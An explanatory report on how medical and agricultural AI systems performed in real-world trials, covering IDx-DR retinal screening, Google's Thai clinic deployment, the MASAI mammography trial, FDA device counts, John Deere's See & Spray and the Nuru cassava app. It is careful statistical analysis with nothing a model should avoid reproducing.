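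The sensitivity is 173/198, or 87.4%, and the specificity is 556/621, or 89.5%. The published figures of 87.2% and 90.7% come from a statistical model that also adjusts the specificity for the deliberate recruitment of higher-risk patients. The program caught all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease. Of the 238 people it would have referred, 65 did not need a referral.

The targets, which the group had discussed with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), were 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. Both estimates met their targets, but the margin of error for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. The formal test only required the group to rule out a sensitivity below 75%. Earlier studies had found that eye doctors examining patients directly caught 33% to 73% of cases by the same grading standard.

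An almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues give three likely reasons for the ten-point drop. In the clinic, beginners took the photographs, the patients were people who came in for care rather than cases from a collection, and the readers had better images than the program did. In the laboratory study, experts had graded the same flat images that the program used, which don't show swelling visible only in depth. Part of the drop therefore comes from a stricter reference standard rather than worse performance by the program.

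The trial also measured how often the program could produce a result. Staff could try up to three times, then widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and try three more times. Nearly a quarter of patients needed the drops, and 33 of 852 still had no usable result. Another 40 people lacked a grade from the readers. If the program had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

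In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA authorised to diagnose without a doctor reading the images. The trial did not track whether patients kept their specialist appointments or whether fewer of them lost their sight.

Later results depended on how doctors defined the disease. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of AI for diabetic retinopathy, describes a test of IDx-DR on patients in a Dutch diabetes programme. The software's sensitivity was 91% by one grading scale and 68% by another, with the same photographs and the same output.

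### Google's system in Thai clinics

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses at local clinics photographed patients' eyes and emailed the pictures to a specialist, often in batches covering several weeks. The answers typically took another one to two weeks. Google offered a network that could grade a photograph while the patient waited.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the system. It rejected photographs below a certain quality because its developers had trained it on good ones and did not want it to guess. But nurses often worked in poor light and photographed dozens of patients an hour. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's report on the study.

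When the system rejected an image, the patient had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid time off. Some nurses believed the rejected pictures showed healthy eyes and spent time retaking or editing them. The system also had to upload each picture over the internet. One nurse said the clinic had managed only ten patients in two hours, although people had been waiting since six in the morning.

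None of these problems would have lowered the network's score on a test set of good photographs. Rejecting doubtful images can raise that score, because it removes the hardest cases. In a clinic, each rejected image leads to a referral, so a stricter threshold protects accuracy but sends more people on wasted trips. Beede and colleagues recommended studying how a clinic works before and during a test of accuracy. Several nurses said that doctors dismissed their readings of the photographs, and they hoped to use the system's results to support those readings.

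A later study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), measured the system's accuracy on 7,651 patients at nine clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. Regional specialists checked every image as a safeguard, and a separate panel of retina specialists decided the correct answers. The table covers retinopathy severe enough to threaten sight.

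| | Google's system | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Share of positive results that were correct | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The system missed fewer cases than the specialists and raised about as many false alarms. Google and a Bangkok hospital paid for the study. The clinics referred 31.5% of all patients, including people with unreadable photographs or poor eyesight as well as those with signs of disease. In a country with 200 specialists, the referral rate matters as much as the system's sensitivity. The study had no comparison group of clinics that kept the old method, so it could not measure whether faster answers led to earlier treatment.

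### The MASAI trial of mammography

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, which finds more cancers than one reader but takes a lot of their time. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), researchers at Lund University tested whether software could identify which mammograms needed a second reader.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the procedure. Between April 2021 and December 2022, nearly 106,000 women attended screening at four sites in southern Sweden. After each examination, a computer assigned the woman at random to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the steps were:

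1. A commercial program, Transpara, gave the examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated it so that about a tenth of examinations received each score.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots. Radiologists had instructions to look at the pictures first and turn on the marks at the end.
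4. Radiologists had instructions to call back women in the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

There were 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the other, a reduction of 44.2%. This is close to the 45% reduction expected if a tenth of examinations have two readers and the rest have one, which averages 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2.

| | AI support | Double reading |
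|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers than those without it and raised almost the same number of false alarms. An interim analysis of the first 80,000 women had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, notes that this difference just missed statistical significance.

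Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and treating them does only damage. Hernström and colleagues therefore looked at the types of cancer found. Of the 76 extra cases, 53 were invasive, most of them small and not yet in the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. About half of these were the highest grade, and the number of lowest-grade ones did not rise. This makes it less likely that the extra cases were mostly harmless, but does not rule out some overdiagnosis.

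The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round. These tend to be aggressive, and a better screening method should leave fewer of them. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with double reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

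The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than the old method's. The upper limit of 1.18 is just below 1.20, so the method passed. But the interval also includes 1, so the 12% reduction could be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the count but a stronger claim than the statistics support. The firm conclusion is that the AI method needed far less reading and did not leave many more interval cancers.

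Gommers and colleagues also report a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, a difference unlikely to be chance. They define an interval cancer as one that screening missed, so

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

For the AI group this is 338/(338 + 82), and for the other group 262/(262 + 93). Most of the improvement comes from the larger number of cancers found, and any harmless cancers among them also raise the sensitivity. If the AI group had found the same 262 cancers as the other group, its sensitivity with 82 interval cancers would have been only 76.2%. Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have made the groups nearly equal. Some of the extra cases are probably cancers that would otherwise have appeared later. If so, the next screening round should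 find fewer cancers in the AI group.

MASAI is much stronger evidence than a test on stored mammograms because it took place in a working screening programme. It tested a whole procedure, including the rule for choosing one or two readers, rather than Transpara alone. The sites used one manufacturer's machines and one version of the program, so a hospital with different machines would still need to check for the kind of shortcut that misled earlier researchers. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI in this way.

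### More than 1,600 authorised devices

Few medical AI products have been tested in a trial like MASAI. In *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, Mesko counts 1,614 devices on the FDA's list as of September 2026, of which 1,230 (76%) are in radiology. The latest decision on that list is dated 29 June 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

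The FDA authorised 42 such devices from 1995 to 2015, then 18 in 2016 and 335 in 2025. The rise began at about the same time as the jump in medical deep learning papers. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that radiology's share peaked at 85.5% from 2020 to 2022 and fell to 77.5% from 2023 to 2025. They count a new version of an old product separately if it has its own authorisation, so the number of distinct products is smaller. They also warn that "authorization is not adoption", because the list does not record whether any hospital uses a device.

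About 96% of the devices reached the market through a procedure called 510(k). The manufacturer has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a new clinical trial. IDx-DR had no such predecessor, so it went through a different procedure for new kinds of device.

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) looked for public evidence on every device authorised up to 5 December 2025. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* summarises the results:

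| Public evidence | Devices, of 1,357 |
|---|---|
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 |
| Trial results posted | 12 |
| Tested on outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions | 3 |

Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial. These counts are probably somewhat low, because the researchers found registrations through links in the FDA's summaries and would have missed later trials that the summaries don't mention. Manufacturers may also have given the FDA evidence that is not public. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, an earlier study of 691 devices, used a different method and also found few devices, six, with data from a randomised trial. Of the 305 devices whose summaries explained how the manufacturer had collected its data, 252 relied only on existing records or images.

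A program that measures the volume of an organ doesn't need a trial with 100,000 women, because it can do its job if the measurement is right. But a program that decides which scans a doctor reads first, or whether a second doctor reads them, can change what happens to patients, so its accuracy on stored images is only part of the evidence needed. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) studied 903 authorised devices and found that those without published information on clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. Weak testing may have caused some of those recalls, but careful manufacturers may also be better at both testing and reporting.

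### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who had supervised the work on AlexNet, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

The ten years ended in 2026, and radiologists are still scarce. Lund University says breast radiologists are in short supply, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of Germany's programme, reports that screening programmes lack radiologists. A shortage does not prove that the profession has grown, but it is the opposite of the surplus that Hinton's advice assumed, and following that advice would have made the shortage worse.

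Hinton was more accurate about the technology. Radiology has far more authorised AI devices than any other specialty, and one radiologist with Transpara did at least as well as two without it on most mammograms. But at least one radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial did not test the program alone. Demand for radiologists' work can also rise. According to the German study, guidelines now also recommend screening for women in their forties and early seventies, which will use up some of the time that AI saves.

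### Camera-guided spraying

Farmers usually spray herbicide over a whole field, including the bare ground between weeds. See & Spray, a system from the tractor maker John Deere, sprays only where it detects a weed. Cameras along the sprayer's arms photograph the ground, a neural network identifies the weeds, and a computer opens the nozzles above them. Deere acquired much of the technology in 2017 when it bought Blue River Technology, a Californian start-up. The first commercial version looked for green plants on bare soil, much as older farm programs did with colour thresholds. Later versions distinguish weeds from a growing crop, which is much harder.

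The saving depends on the field as well as the network. Suppose a nozzle sprays a patch of area *a* whenever the patch contains a weed, and the weeds are scattered at random with *D* per square metre. The share of herbicide saved is then the share of patches without weeds:

saving = e^(−D·a)

For patches of 0.25 m² and a network that makes no mistakes, this gives:

| Weeds per square metre | Herbicide saved |
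|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% |
| 1 | 78% |
| 5 | 29% |

Real weeds often grow in clumps, which leaves more patches empty and raises the saving. The same machine can save nearly all the herbicide in one field and little in another. Deere advertises its own figures for average savings across its customers' fields, and a farmer with a weedier field should expect less. Many farmers still spray the whole field with a second kind of herbicide that stops seeds from sprouting, so the saving applies to only part of their herbicide bill.

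A large herbicide saving can also come from missed weeds, because a network that misses half of them sprays less than one that finds them all. An independent trial therefore has to count the surviving weeds and weigh the harvest from strips treated with See & Spray and from ordinarily sprayed strips beside them in the same field. One season may not be enough, since a missed weed can drop seeds that sprout the next year.

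### The Nuru phone app

Nuru, the phone app that the PlantVillage group had planned, detects diseases of cassava, a staple crop in much of Africa. It works without an internet connection, so it avoids the upload delays that Thai nurses faced. The developers trained the cassava model on pictures taken in fields in Tanzania, not on pictures of leaves laid on paper like those that had caused errors in Mohanty and colleagues' networks.

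Ramcharan and colleagues (2019) found that even after training on field pictures, the model did worse on a phone in a Tanzanian field than on its original test images, mainly because it missed more of the diseased leaflets. Mrisho and colleagues (2020) found that the Nuru app identified symptoms more accurately than East African farmers and the agricultural officers who advise them. The app improved when it examined several leaves of a plant instead of one. A sick plant may have some leaves without symptoms, so checking more of them gives the app more chances to find the disease.

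Comparing the app with the people farmers would otherwise ask is more useful than another score on PlantVillage, but members of the team that built Nuru took part in both studies, so neither is fully independent. Both studies also measured diagnosis rather than harvests. Cassava's main viral diseases have no cure, so a correct diagnosis helps only if the farmer can remove infected plants or obtain healthy cuttings for the next planting.

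### Who pays, who regulates and how soon errors show

Patients bear the physical harm of a wrong diagnosis, and the clinic or doctor usually faces the legal claim. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer of IDx-DR instead accepts liability by contract, which gives it a direct reason to avoid errors. On a farm, the person who chooses the system usually also bears the losses from its mistakes. A large-scale grain farmer who buys a sprayer can compare this year's herbicide bill with last year's and stop using the machine. A smallholder who trusts a free app may lose a season's food and is unlikely to recover the loss from the developer.

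US regulation also differs between medicine and farming. The FDA reviews a diagnostic program before its manufacturer can sell it, though the manufacturer often only has to show that the program is similar to an older product. In farming, regulators approve herbicides and set rules for their use, but no agency has to approve the accuracy of the cameras that aim them or of apps that identify leaf diseases. Farmers therefore rely more on independent trials and on neighbours who have already tried the system.

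Farmers can check some results quickly, because surviving weeds are visible within weeks and the harvest comes within months. The MASAI researchers published their interval cancer results almost five years after the first woman joined the trial. When results take that long, hospitals may already be buying a newer version of the software than the one tested. In retinal screening, a specialist can check a diagnosis the same day but may need years to learn whether it saved anyone's sight. Plant disease diagnoses can also be slow to check, and a farmer who removes a healthy plant on an app's advice may never find out that the app was wrong.
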